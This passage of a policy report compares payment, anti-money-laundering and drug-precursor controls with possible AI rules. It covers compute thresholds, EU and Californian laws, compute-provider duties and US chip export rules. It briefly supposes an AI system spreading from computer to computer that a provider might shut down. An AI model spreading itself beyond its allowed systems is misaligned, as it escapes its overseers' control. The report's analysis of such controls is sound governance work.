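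For *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tried to place 676 orders over two years with 40 sales programmes, the businesses that ran the shops and paid spammers a commission. Twenty-five of the programmes sold pharmaceuticals and 15 sold counterfeit software. The researchers also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints, and in all but a handful of cases the merchant account disappeared within 30 days.

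A business could survive the closure of its account. Of the 16 software accounts that went out of use after drawing complaints, 6 belonged to programmes with which the researchers could never again complete an order. For pharmacies, the figure was only 4 of 32. Among accounts that went out of use without a complaint, the share was 18% for both kinds of goods. The complaints therefore seem to have put some software sellers out of business, whereas most pharmacies moved to another bank. Moving was still expensive, because banks often held back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months and could keep it when they closed the account. Some programmes probably lost more than $1 million this way.

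McCoy and colleagues attribute much of the difference to one large software company, which complained about every programme and then about each new account. The security news site Krebs on Security (2012) quotes Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, as saying that this at first "shut down the entire business for everyone". The pharmacy trade was larger and more profitable, and the complaints against it were less thorough.

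Sellers found several ways to avoid complaints:

- Two software programmes removed the complaining company's products and carried on selling other brands. Only the owner of a brand could complain about its misuse, so their banks left the accounts open.
- Some pharmacies replaced Viagra and other branded drugs with generic versions.
- Others disguised their sales as cosmetics or groceries. Almost half of the pharmacy payments in the last eight months of the study carried a false category.
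- Some demanded photo identification to keep out test buyers. This also drove away real customers, and one spammer reported that only about 10% of orders were going through.

In a later talk, *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, McCoy described payment processors that had built systems to block test purchases while letting real orders through.

The results for software rest on only 16 accounts, and every order used Visa. Some orders may have failed because a shop had recognised the researchers, not because it had lost its bank. The data end less than a year after the software campaign began, so they cannot show whether the trade recovered later.

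### Customer checks by banks

Anti-money-laundering rules require banks to verify their customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. In *Anti-money laundering*, Pol (2020) estimates that this system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the figures behind the estimate: authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

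Pol warns that the data are "poorly validated" and that the findings cannot be definitive. The total amount of criminal money is especially uncertain because criminals hide it. But even if the true total were only a tenth of Pol's figure, authorities would be intercepting 1% of it.

A bigger weakness is that intercepted money is a poor measure of what the rules achieve. ACC Docket's *“Almost Completely Ineffective” Money Laundering Regulations* describes the interception rate as a proxy for disrupting crime. If someone abandons a fraud because no bank will take the proceeds, the rules have worked, but the authorities have intercepted nothing. Bank records may also help the police convict people whose money they never recover. Dividing compliance costs by recovered money therefore does not show whether the rules are worth their cost.

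Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) provide some evidence about crime itself. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international anti-money-laundering standards, evaluates countries at different times, so the researchers could compare countries before and after an evaluation. Detected cases of money laundering rose by 31%, but they found no measurable effect on drug trafficking, human trafficking or fraud. Trade between countries fell by 4% on average, while foreign direct investment rose by 8%. These results concern stricter enforcement in countries that already had rules, so crime might still be worse with no rules at all. But they suggest that Pol's pessimism is not just a result of counting confiscated money.

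Researchers disagree about why anti-money-laundering rules have failed. Nershi (2024), in *How Strong are AML Regulations in Practice*, argues that scholars have overlooked how often intermediaries fail to do the required checks. Pol thinks that blaming banks is a "convenient fiction" and that the system's design may be at fault. If Nershi is right, stricter supervision of banks could still make the rules work, whereas Pol's explanation implies that it would mostly add costs. The dispute also matters for Tuch's proposal to make gatekeepers report their suspicions, because it borrows from these rules.

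### What made some effects last longer than others

Controls worked best where a few companies supplied a large part of the market. In the review by Giommoni and colleagues, both closures of a rogue chemical company were effective, compared with five of the ten interventions aimed at wholesalers and seven of the 25 aimed at retail sales. However, the effects of the 1995 closure, among the largest in the review, were almost gone within eighteen months because producers found chemicals elsewhere.

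Two controls on chemicals used to make cocaine suggest that a control's effect lasts longer when producers have no easy substitute. In 1989 the United States began to regulate potassium permanganate, which producers use to purify cocaine. Cocaine prices rose by 36%, but the reduction in supply lasted only one or two years. Sodium permanganate works the same way, and American production and exports of it surged in the early 2000s. After the government regulated that chemical too, in 2006, the price of cocaine doubled and the share of Americans who had used cocaine in the past year fell by 32%. Researchers saw little or no recovery over the next five to eight years. The second rule's effect probably lasted because the rule removed the obvious substitute, though other causes could have contributed over such a long period.

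Regulators can't always block substitutes. After international rules banned the two main precursors of fentanyl, producers switched to others, according to *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care*. Levchenko and colleagues also considered substitutes when they recommended acting against banks rather than domain registrars. Registrars were concentrated too, as one Russian registrar had sold almost 40% of the domains in the spam they studied. But a spammer could buy a new domain for less than a dollar, while a new merchant account with a bank took days or weeks to arrange.

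**The intermediary's own incentives.** Banks had a good reason to serve dubious shops, because high-risk merchants could pay 10% or more of their sales in card fees, while an ordinary shop might pay less than 2%. Visa's threats made these customers a liability. The complaints also came with proof, so the bank did not have to investigate anyone. Under anti-money-laundering rules, by contrast, banks must find suspicious customers themselves, at their own expense, and most of the benefit goes to other people.

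When a rule leaves intermediaries a legal alternative, they may switch to it, as some chemical wholesalers did. In April 1994 a US rule required sellers of ephedrine tablets to keep records and report on sales. Illegal laboratories soon changed their ingredients, as the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) warned in *Combination Ephedrine And Pseudoephedrine Drug Products Are Being Seized*. By June 1995 the DEA had documented that several legal wholesalers supplying these laboratories had also switched to products that combined ephedrine with another medicine and were not covered by the rule.

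**Speed of enforcement.** Federal limits did not cover the combination products until 1996 and 1997, so producers had two or three years to use those products. The software company could close accounts about as fast as sellers could open them, because a complaint took less than a month and a new account could take weeks. Levchenko and colleagues had proposed a faster method, in which American card issuers would refuse payments to any bank that test purchases had linked to spam. They expected issuers to update the blacklist faster than sellers could find new banks.

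### Comparing AI chips, training data and app stores

The table compares three targets of AI rules with the campaign against counterfeit software, which was the clearest success, and with the controls that people quickly got around.

| Condition | AI chips | Training data | App stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Like the success. A few companies design and make the most advanced chips. | Like the failures. Anyone can collect text from the web. | Like the success. Apple and Google run the main stores for phones. |
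| Few substitutes | Partly like the success. New factories take years to build, but developers can use older chips or better algorithms. | Like the failures. Developers can use other sources or generate new data. | Like the failures. Users can open a website instead. |
| Intermediary's incentives | Like the failures unless penalties are high. Sellers profit from large orders. | Mixed. Some owners want to stop the use of their work, while others want payment for it. | Mixed. A store earns commission, but removing one app costs it little. |
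| Fast enforcement | Like the failures so far. The US took four years to restrict chips bound for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. | Like the failures. A lawsuit can last longer than a training run. | Like the success. A store can remove an app within days. |

Controls on chips look more promising than controls on drug precursors because nobody could replace TSMC or ASML in four months. But chip controls take longer to have an effect, because a developer can use the same chips for years, while a methamphetamine producer uses up chemicals with every batch. Once the chips are out of date, the effect could last much longer than it did for drugs.

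Production can also move abroad. Giommoni and colleagues cite an estimate by Freylejer and Orr that American state limits on cold medicines raised the cost of making methamphetamine by 114% to 190%. Imports from Mexico then offset 62% to 83% of the effect on prices. A domestic limit on compute could similarly shift training to other countries. Export controls on chips reduce that risk because they also restrict foreign developers.

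Data is even harder to control than chemicals because anyone can copy it after publication. Like the software company that complained to Visa, copyright owners have their own reasons to pursue violations and can recognise their own work. But a developer can remove one publisher's books and train on the rest, much as two software programmes dropped the products of the company that complained. A shop also needs its bank for every sale, whereas a developer needs the data mainly during training. A complaint that succeeds after training does little to stop the model unless a court or regulator can also order its deletion.

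App stores, like card networks, are few and can act quickly. A store also doesn't need a test purchase to identify an app's developer, because the developer has an account with it. But stores control much less of the developer's business. Card networks carried more than 95% of the revenue of one large online pharmacy that McCoy and other researchers had studied, while an AI developer can reach its users through a website or sell access to other companies. Cutting off payments also hurts only people who need the money. It would not stop a government that builds a model for its own use, or a group that wants to cause harm and is willing to pay for it.

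The measure of success may also differ for AI. Halving hospital admissions is a large benefit, but if a single AI system could cause a catastrophe, halving the number of developers able to build one would leave much of the danger in place. A delay of eighteen months could still be valuable if developers or governments used it to prepare, a benefit the drug researchers had no reason to measure.

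## Deciding which developers a rule covers

A rule on AI developers can miss its target, as many controls on drug precursors did. The rule's trigger is the condition that decides which developers have duties. It should identify those whose models could be dangerous, and someone has to be able to check whether a developer meets it. The table compares four triggers that lawmakers have used or researchers have proposed.

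| Trigger | What it covers | What it misses | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The largest training runs, before they start | Efficient models, and models that gain ability by computing for longer when they answer | The developer, and partly whoever owns the chips |
| Company size | Everything a large developer does, including work it never releases | Small companies with capable models | Auditors and tax authorities |
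| Type of training data | Small specialised models in sensitive fields | General models that pick up the same skill from ordinary text | Only someone with access to the dataset |
| Measured capability | Any model that passes a test for a dangerous ability, however the developer built it | Abilities that nobody tested for | The developer, and outside testers who have access to the model |

### Estimating training compute

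Researchers usually estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer first runs the model forwards to make a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. It then works backwards through the model to work out how to change each parameter. This takes about 4N operations, because the computer has to calculate how the error depends on the output of each layer as well as on each parameter. The total is about 6N operations per token, so C is about 6ND.

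Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Someone who doesn't know the number of parameters (N) or training tokens (D) can estimate the total computation by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the training time. For example, 16,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 69 days for the Llama run. A cloud provider has most of these figures for its customers but may not know which chips were used for training. The American rule on foreign data centres avoids this problem by counting installed processing performance.

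Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so N in the formula should include only that fraction. If a model had 405 billion parameters but used a tenth of them for each token, training it on the same text would take 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good attempts. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites industry estimates that everything after the initial training took 10% to 20% of total training compute, up from about 1% when lawmakers first considered compute thresholds.

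Outsiders often can't calculate how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Our World in Data presents estimates of training computation that the research group Epoch AI has collected for notable AI models. About half of the models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. The highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### What the European and Californian thresholds require

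The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Training the Llama model took almost four times the European threshold and 38% of the Californian one.

In Europe, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold. It must test the model, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce any systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer also has the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, such as publishing a summary of the training content. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever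 is higher.

California's SB 53 requires less. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a short report when it releases the model. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. The law's fines apply only to these larger developers.

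The two laws also count compute differently. The European total includes compute used to generate synthetic training data. California's definition covers the original training run and later modifications, such as reinforcement learning, but doesn't mention synthetic data.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list other cases that a precise definition would have to settle. A training run may crash and restart from an earlier point, repeating some of the work. A developer may try a new technique that adds nothing to the model. Some future models may keep learning after release, in which case all the computing they do for users might count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could answer these questions, but that states would answer them differently and companies would use the ambiguities to stay just below a threshold.

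### How a fixed threshold ages

A threshold written as a number of operations goes out of date as algorithms improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They combined 1,324 test results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, and then described the score with a simple equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

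Here k measures how much a model gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To find k, the researchers compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same score with about one-sixth as much compute each year, because the logarithm of the compute needed fell by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77.

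The estimate is very uncertain, because k comes from only three families of four models each. Two families imply that the compute needed falls four- or fivefold a year, and the third implies twentyfold. The full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of about threefold.

The table shows what these rates would mean for a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

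| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | Time until it falls below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| Twentyfold | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 9 months |

At the central rate, California's threshold would stop covering new models with this capability almost immediately, and Europe's within a year and a half. Small developers might benefit more slowly from algorithmic improvements. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little, or even do harm, in small training runs and are useful only in large ones. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for this, so they assumed the same rate at every scale.

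A disclosure from Anthropic suggests that the problem already exists. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning and calls it "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most Claude models, not all, so the strongest ones may have used more. Nesov added that monitoring depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need, which the disclosure does not settle.

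SB 53 would still apply to Anthropic if even one of its models was above the threshold. But the company wouldn't have to give California a release report for models below it, and a competitor that used only the more efficient methods might have no duties under the law.

Training compute also leaves out the computing that a model does when it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early model trained to reason at length before it responds. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming and almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the thresholds in the EU law, a revoked US order and British guidance, and found that none of them imposes duties based on this kind of computing. Ansari suggests that a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training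 when the model answers at once might need only 10²⁴ if the model can make repeated attempts or reason for longer. Developers can also stay below a threshold by building on existing models, for example by fine-tuning one (training it a little further on new examples).

Lawmakers can update the compute threshold, but they first need to decide what it should track. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) says the threshold should rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. The compute behind notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, so a threshold that kept pace would rise from 10²⁶ to about 1.8 × 10²⁷ in two years. A threshold meant to catch one dangerous ability would instead have to fall to about 2.8 × 10²⁴, more than 600 times lower. Raising the threshold exempts small companies, but it also exempts newer models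 that can do everything last year's frontier models could.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this by regulating the companies that build frontier models. As an example, they suggest covering companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development (R&D) for general-purpose AI. They compare AI with finance, where products change quickly and the law often regulates the bank. Drugs, by contrast, stay the same after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

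A company trigger also covers dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to guard an algorithm that a foreign government could use to build powerful models of its own, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each far below any compute threshold. Officials also wouldn't have to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one. They could ask the company to report regularly on any dangerous abilities it has found in anything it trains, stores or runs.

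Spending is fairly easy to check, because companies already keep audited accounts. A developer could split its spending among several subsidiaries, but courts and regulators have long experience of treating linked companies as one, and there are few frontier developers to watch. Deciding which spending counts may be harder. The sample definition covers work intended to produce models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", so a company could argue that its research had a more modest aim.

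A spending threshold also becomes outdated, although Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to need fewer changes than a compute threshold. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If other companies' budgets also grow, a $1 billion threshold will cover many more of them. That would burden more companies, but the leading developers would stay covered as they became more efficient.

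The main gap in coverage is small companies with capable models. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, modelled a developer with a fixed training budget of $1,000 competing with a leader whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The leader pulls ahead at first, but each increase in compute improves its AI model's predictions by less, so the small developer eventually starts to catch up. If the small developer instead has a budget like that of GPT-2, which cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, the leader's modelled advantage peaks in the early to mid 2020s.

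In real-world data, Gundlach and colleagues found that models that were cheap to run were catching up with the best ones on a standard test, but their evidence on models that were cheap to train was inconclusive. The theory concerns how well a model predicts a fixed body of human text, and the researchers are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach a model things that are not in human text.

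Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a company trigger would be inadequate if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons. They admit they don't have "any very good answer" for that case. If only a few smaller companies could build such models, a separate rule could cover them, but they doubt the number would stay small for long. They also recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

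SB 53 combines the two approaches. Its strictest duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have revenue above $500 million. This protects start-ups from the heavier paperwork, but it also lets a developer avoid those duties by staying below either threshold. A rich company whose algorithms are efficient enough to keep its models under the compute threshold has no duties under the law, and a start-up that trains an enormous model with investors' money has only the basic ones until its revenue passes $500 million. A trigger based on R&D spending would treat that start-up more sensibly, because it would count what the company spends on building AI rather than what it sells.

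California's SB 27, a bill introduced in December 2026, uses both spending and computing power to decide which developers it covers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI R&D in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The relatively low compute threshold makes it harder for a large developer to avoid the rule by training models more efficiently. The spending threshold exempts small companies, including any that are dangerous.

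### Using training data as the trigger

In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) argue that regulators should look at what a model learned from and what people use it for. Their example is a medical model trained mainly on English-language literature from North American hospitals, which may give unreliable answers about patients in rural African clinics. Later adjustments can't fully correct this. Because the model is small, a compute threshold would not cover it.

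Under their proposal, developers would disclose which subjects the training data cover, where the data came from, how recent they are, and how the model performs on measures of bias. An industry body or a government institute would then rate the model for particular uses, much as the American video game industry rates games for different ages. Auditors would check the disclosures.

The approach suits harms that come from using a model in the wrong place, the kind Frazier and Reddie mostly discuss. It works less well for finding a general-purpose model that could help with a cyberattack. The leading developers all train on huge collections of web text, code and books, so a description of the data would not separate the dangerous models from the rest. A model can also learn to write attack software through reinforcement learning, without any unusual text in its training data.

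Verification is also difficult. Auditors can't read 15 trillion tokens, so they would have to sample the data or search it for particular material. Developers may resist even that, because the data are a trade secret and a full list could help copyright owners sue them.

A data trigger works better when the risky data are distinctive. The US presidential order of October 2023, since revoked, set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The lower threshold let the government learn about small biology models without collecting reports from every developer of a small chatbot. The order would have covered a general model also trained on a lot of biology data only if the model exceeded the higher threshold.

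### Measuring what a model can do

A test of dangerous abilities most directly measures what lawmakers care about, and better algorithms don't help a developer escape it. But a developer can't run the test until it has a model. Belfield argues that this is too late if the model can already cause harm or if someone steals it during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that researchers disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. A developer would also have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring new duties.

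AI companies have discussed a measure that falls between compute and capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits, based partly on "loss", and not cross them until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It has an advantage over a count of operations because it improves when algorithms do. However, as Kaplan explains in response, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

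Only the developer can measure a model's loss or run the most thorough tests, unless it gives outsiders access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to give independent evaluators about as much access as the company's own risk assessors have. A law that relied on capability tests would have to make such access compulsory, because the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to offer it.

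### Using compute as a first filter

Compute thresholds are easier to defend if they only decide whom officials look at first. Because a developer can calculate its compute in advance, it can notify the government and plan its tests in time. Belfield notes that only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so the government would have few cases to examine. Ansari thinks thresholds are useful for this purpose but not enough on their own. Even Frazier and Reddie accept that high compute could be a reason to look more closely at a model's data and uses.

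In a system like this, a developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and any stricter duties would depend on the results. The developer could no longer avoid those duties by not testing. Mistakes would also do less harm, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold would face some paperwork and a round of tests, but no ban or licensing requirement.

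Compliance costs still matter to smaller companies. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a draft federal bill by Anthropic that would set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks also argued that the threshold is about a hundredth of what leading models use, and that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily.

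If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs roughly $14 million. A well-funded start-up can afford that, so Sacks is right that the threshold would cover more than the largest companies. Whether it would hurt start-ups depends on the duties attached to it. Sending a notice and running standard tests might add little to the $14 million, but a long wait for a licence could ruin a small company.

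Someone also needs the power to adjust the criteria for coverage. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new act of parliament. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses none. In California, a state department has to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

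Adjusting the threshold has limits, however. Belfield's defence assumes that progress will continue to depend on enormous training runs, and he accepts that his defence would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly. If the Commission cut its threshold sixfold every year, it would reach about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP after two years. The Commission's guidelines use 10²³ as a rough minimum for calling a model general-purpose, so the threshold would then exempt very few general-purpose models.

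## Placing duties on chip sellers and cloud providers

A developer that has to report its training compute could make a mistake or lie, but officials can check the figure with whoever sold or rented out the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that the law should give part of this job to compute providers, meaning firms that make computing power available for AI. The definition covers both Amazon, which rents chips to the public, and Meta, which mostly supplies itself. These duties would supplement direct rules on developers, such as the EU's AI Act.

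### Four duties for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues give providers four roles: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing the rules.

Security matters because a thief who copies a model's parameters from a data centre does not have to train the model, and so avoids every threshold and licence that applied to the developer. The provider controls the building, the servers and the network, so it can stop intruders whom the developer might never notice. It can also protect models that many businesses rely on, where an attack on the servers could shut down dozens of critical services at once.

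Keeping records means noting who used how much compute, and when. If someone later uses a model to attack a hospital, investigators can trace the work to a real person or company. Officials can also use the records to look for developers that failed to report a large training run. The paper treats reporting to the government as a separate question, so a law could require providers to keep records but hand them over only during an investigation.

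A provider verifies what a customer says by checking whether it is true. For example, if a customer claims to be a drug company, the provider might look it up in an official register. It might also compare the training compute that a developer reported with the provider's own figures. If the law required a licence for some models, the provider could check that a model had one before running it.

Enforcement means restricting or cutting off a customer's access. A provider could refuse to run an unlicensed model, or shut down an AI system that was spreading from computer to computer. Heim and colleagues propose this role only for some cases. A provider could mistakenly cut off a model that a hospital or bank depends on. A law could reduce this risk by having providers act only on a regulator's order, except in emergencies, so that a cloud company's staff would rarely have to decide which models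 are dangerous.

Other industries already do similar work. Airlines maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to let some people board. Banks have comparable duties under anti-money-laundering rules. Compute providers would have fewer customers to check than banks, which may have millions. Heim and colleagues want to cover only workloads that cost tens of millions of dollars or more, so a provider could investigate each of these customers properly.

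### What a provider can and cannot see

Providers already collect a lot of information to bill customers and keep their machines running. Heim and colleagues think providers could use it to infer what kind of work a customer is doing and how much compute it takes, without reading the customer's code or data.

| What officials want to know | Can the provider find out? |
|---|---|
| Who the customer is | Yes, from billing details and identity checks, although finding the ultimate owner may take more work. |
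| Whether the customer is training a large model or running a finished one | Probably, from patterns in chip and network activity. |
| How much compute the customer has used | Yes, from the number of chips, the hours and how busy the chips were. |
| What data the model learned from | Not without access to the customer's code and data. |
| Whether the developer ran a particular safety test | Not without the same access. |

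Training a model and running it look different to an outside observer. A large training run usually keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, and the chips constantly exchange updates. When a developer serves a finished model to the public, the chips work in smaller groups, and their activity rises and falls with the number of users.

A cloud provider can measure a customer's compute mostly by arithmetic. Suppose a customer rents 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days. Each chip can perform at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. The provider can calculate from the bill alone that the customer used at most about 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If hardware data show that the chips averaged 40% of their maximum speed, the real total was about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

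That figure could still mislead a regulator. It might cover one model or twenty failed experiments, and the customer might have started from a model someone else had trained. If a developer rents from several companies, each has a record of only part of the total, so a regulator would have to collect and combine the records. Some customers will try to disguise their identity or their work, which Heim and colleagues list among the problems researchers still have to solve.

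Officials need another way to learn about training data or safety tests. One possibility is confidential computing, in which special hardware hides a customer's code and data even from the owner of the machine. With more research, developers might be able to use it to prove that they ran a certain test without revealing the model. Until then, a provider can help enforce a compute threshold but can't tell whether a model is dangerous.

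### American attempts before 2026

The January 2024 cloud proposal would have required providers to keep some records, but only on foreign customers. Heim and colleagues recommended extending this to American customers who use frontier-scale compute, because a domestic developer could just as well build a dangerous system.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security also proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and from owners of clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked President Biden's order of October 2023, removing the basis for the reports on training in both proposals. The identity check still had a basis in Trump's own order of January 2021, but it was still only a proposal in March 2025.

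The AI Diffusion Rule was far more ambitious. Biden's administration published it on 15 January 2025, five days before he left office. It divided countries into tiers with different licensing conditions for advanced chips, and would also have controlled exports of some models' parameters. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes opposition from chip and AI executives, who expected the rule to hold back development, and from European Union officials, who feared losing access to chips they needed.

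SIA (2025), the trade association of the American chip industry, complained that the government had written the rule without formally consulting companies, and called it "poorly calibrated". Its members sell chips, so they had a reason to oppose a limit on sales. The government had no time left to win over its critics. Companies did not have to comply with the licensing requirements until 15 May 2025, and the Trump administration dropped them that month, so the rule provides no evidence about whether worldwide licensing would have worked.

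### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The bureau used its powers under a 2018 export law to issue the next rule without the usual prior notice and comment, as Johnson reports, and the rule took effect three days later. The public can still comment until 19 January 2027. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text.

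ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives an example of the renting that the rule targets. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials also suspect it of diverting chips to China itself. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. A month later Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Reports cited in the article put the two firms' deals at $12 billion, which suggests how much business a seller can lose by scrutinising a customer.

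**Who needs a licence.** The duty to get a licence falls on whoever exports the chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers data centres that serve companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or companies whose ultimate parent is based there, even if they get access through a middleman. Officials decide applications case by case.

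The rule also applies to American chips inside foreign products. US export law often exempts a foreign product if American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption doesn't apply here, so putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the need for a licence.

A supplier needs the licence if it has "knowledge" of how the data centre will use the chips. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when someone deliberately avoids finding out. The rule also requires chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them. A seller that accepts a customer's word despite obvious warning signs therefore takes a legal risk.

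**Linked data centres.** The threshold of 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" applies to one data centre or to several linked ones together. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data so that they operate as one. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s at each of two linked sites, the 800 chips together exceed the threshold. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the chips for such customers separate from the rest, and suggests that the industry comment on how the rule adds sites together.

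The duty continues after the first sale, so a later change in who uses the chips can create a need for a licence. Suppose a seller ships 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Norway that serves only European companies. The seller needs no licence under this clause. If the operator later rents 1,000 of the chips to a company with a parent in Shanghai, the operator needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand. This part of the rule comes closest to regulating the cloud business directly, because an operator has to keep checking its customers for as long as it has the chips.

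Online shops and social networks use recommender systems, a type of AI that chooses which products or videos to show people. The bureau exempts commercial recommender systems because it thinks they pose less of a threat to national security. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports two conditions: the customer must use the access exclusively for recommendations, and someone must file reports. The same chips can also train a language model, so an operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running. Billing records can't show this. Hardware data may distinguish training from everyday use, but recommender systems also need training, and telling that apart from language-model training may require inspecting the customer's code.

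Data centres that already rent large amounts of compute to the listed companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". Their legal position is complicated because their chips arrived before the rule existed. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that the bureau has narrowed, but not entirely abandoned, its old view that renting compute is not an export. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about earlier arrangements contestable. The threat may work anyway, because a data centre that loses access to new American chips will struggle to compete within a few years.

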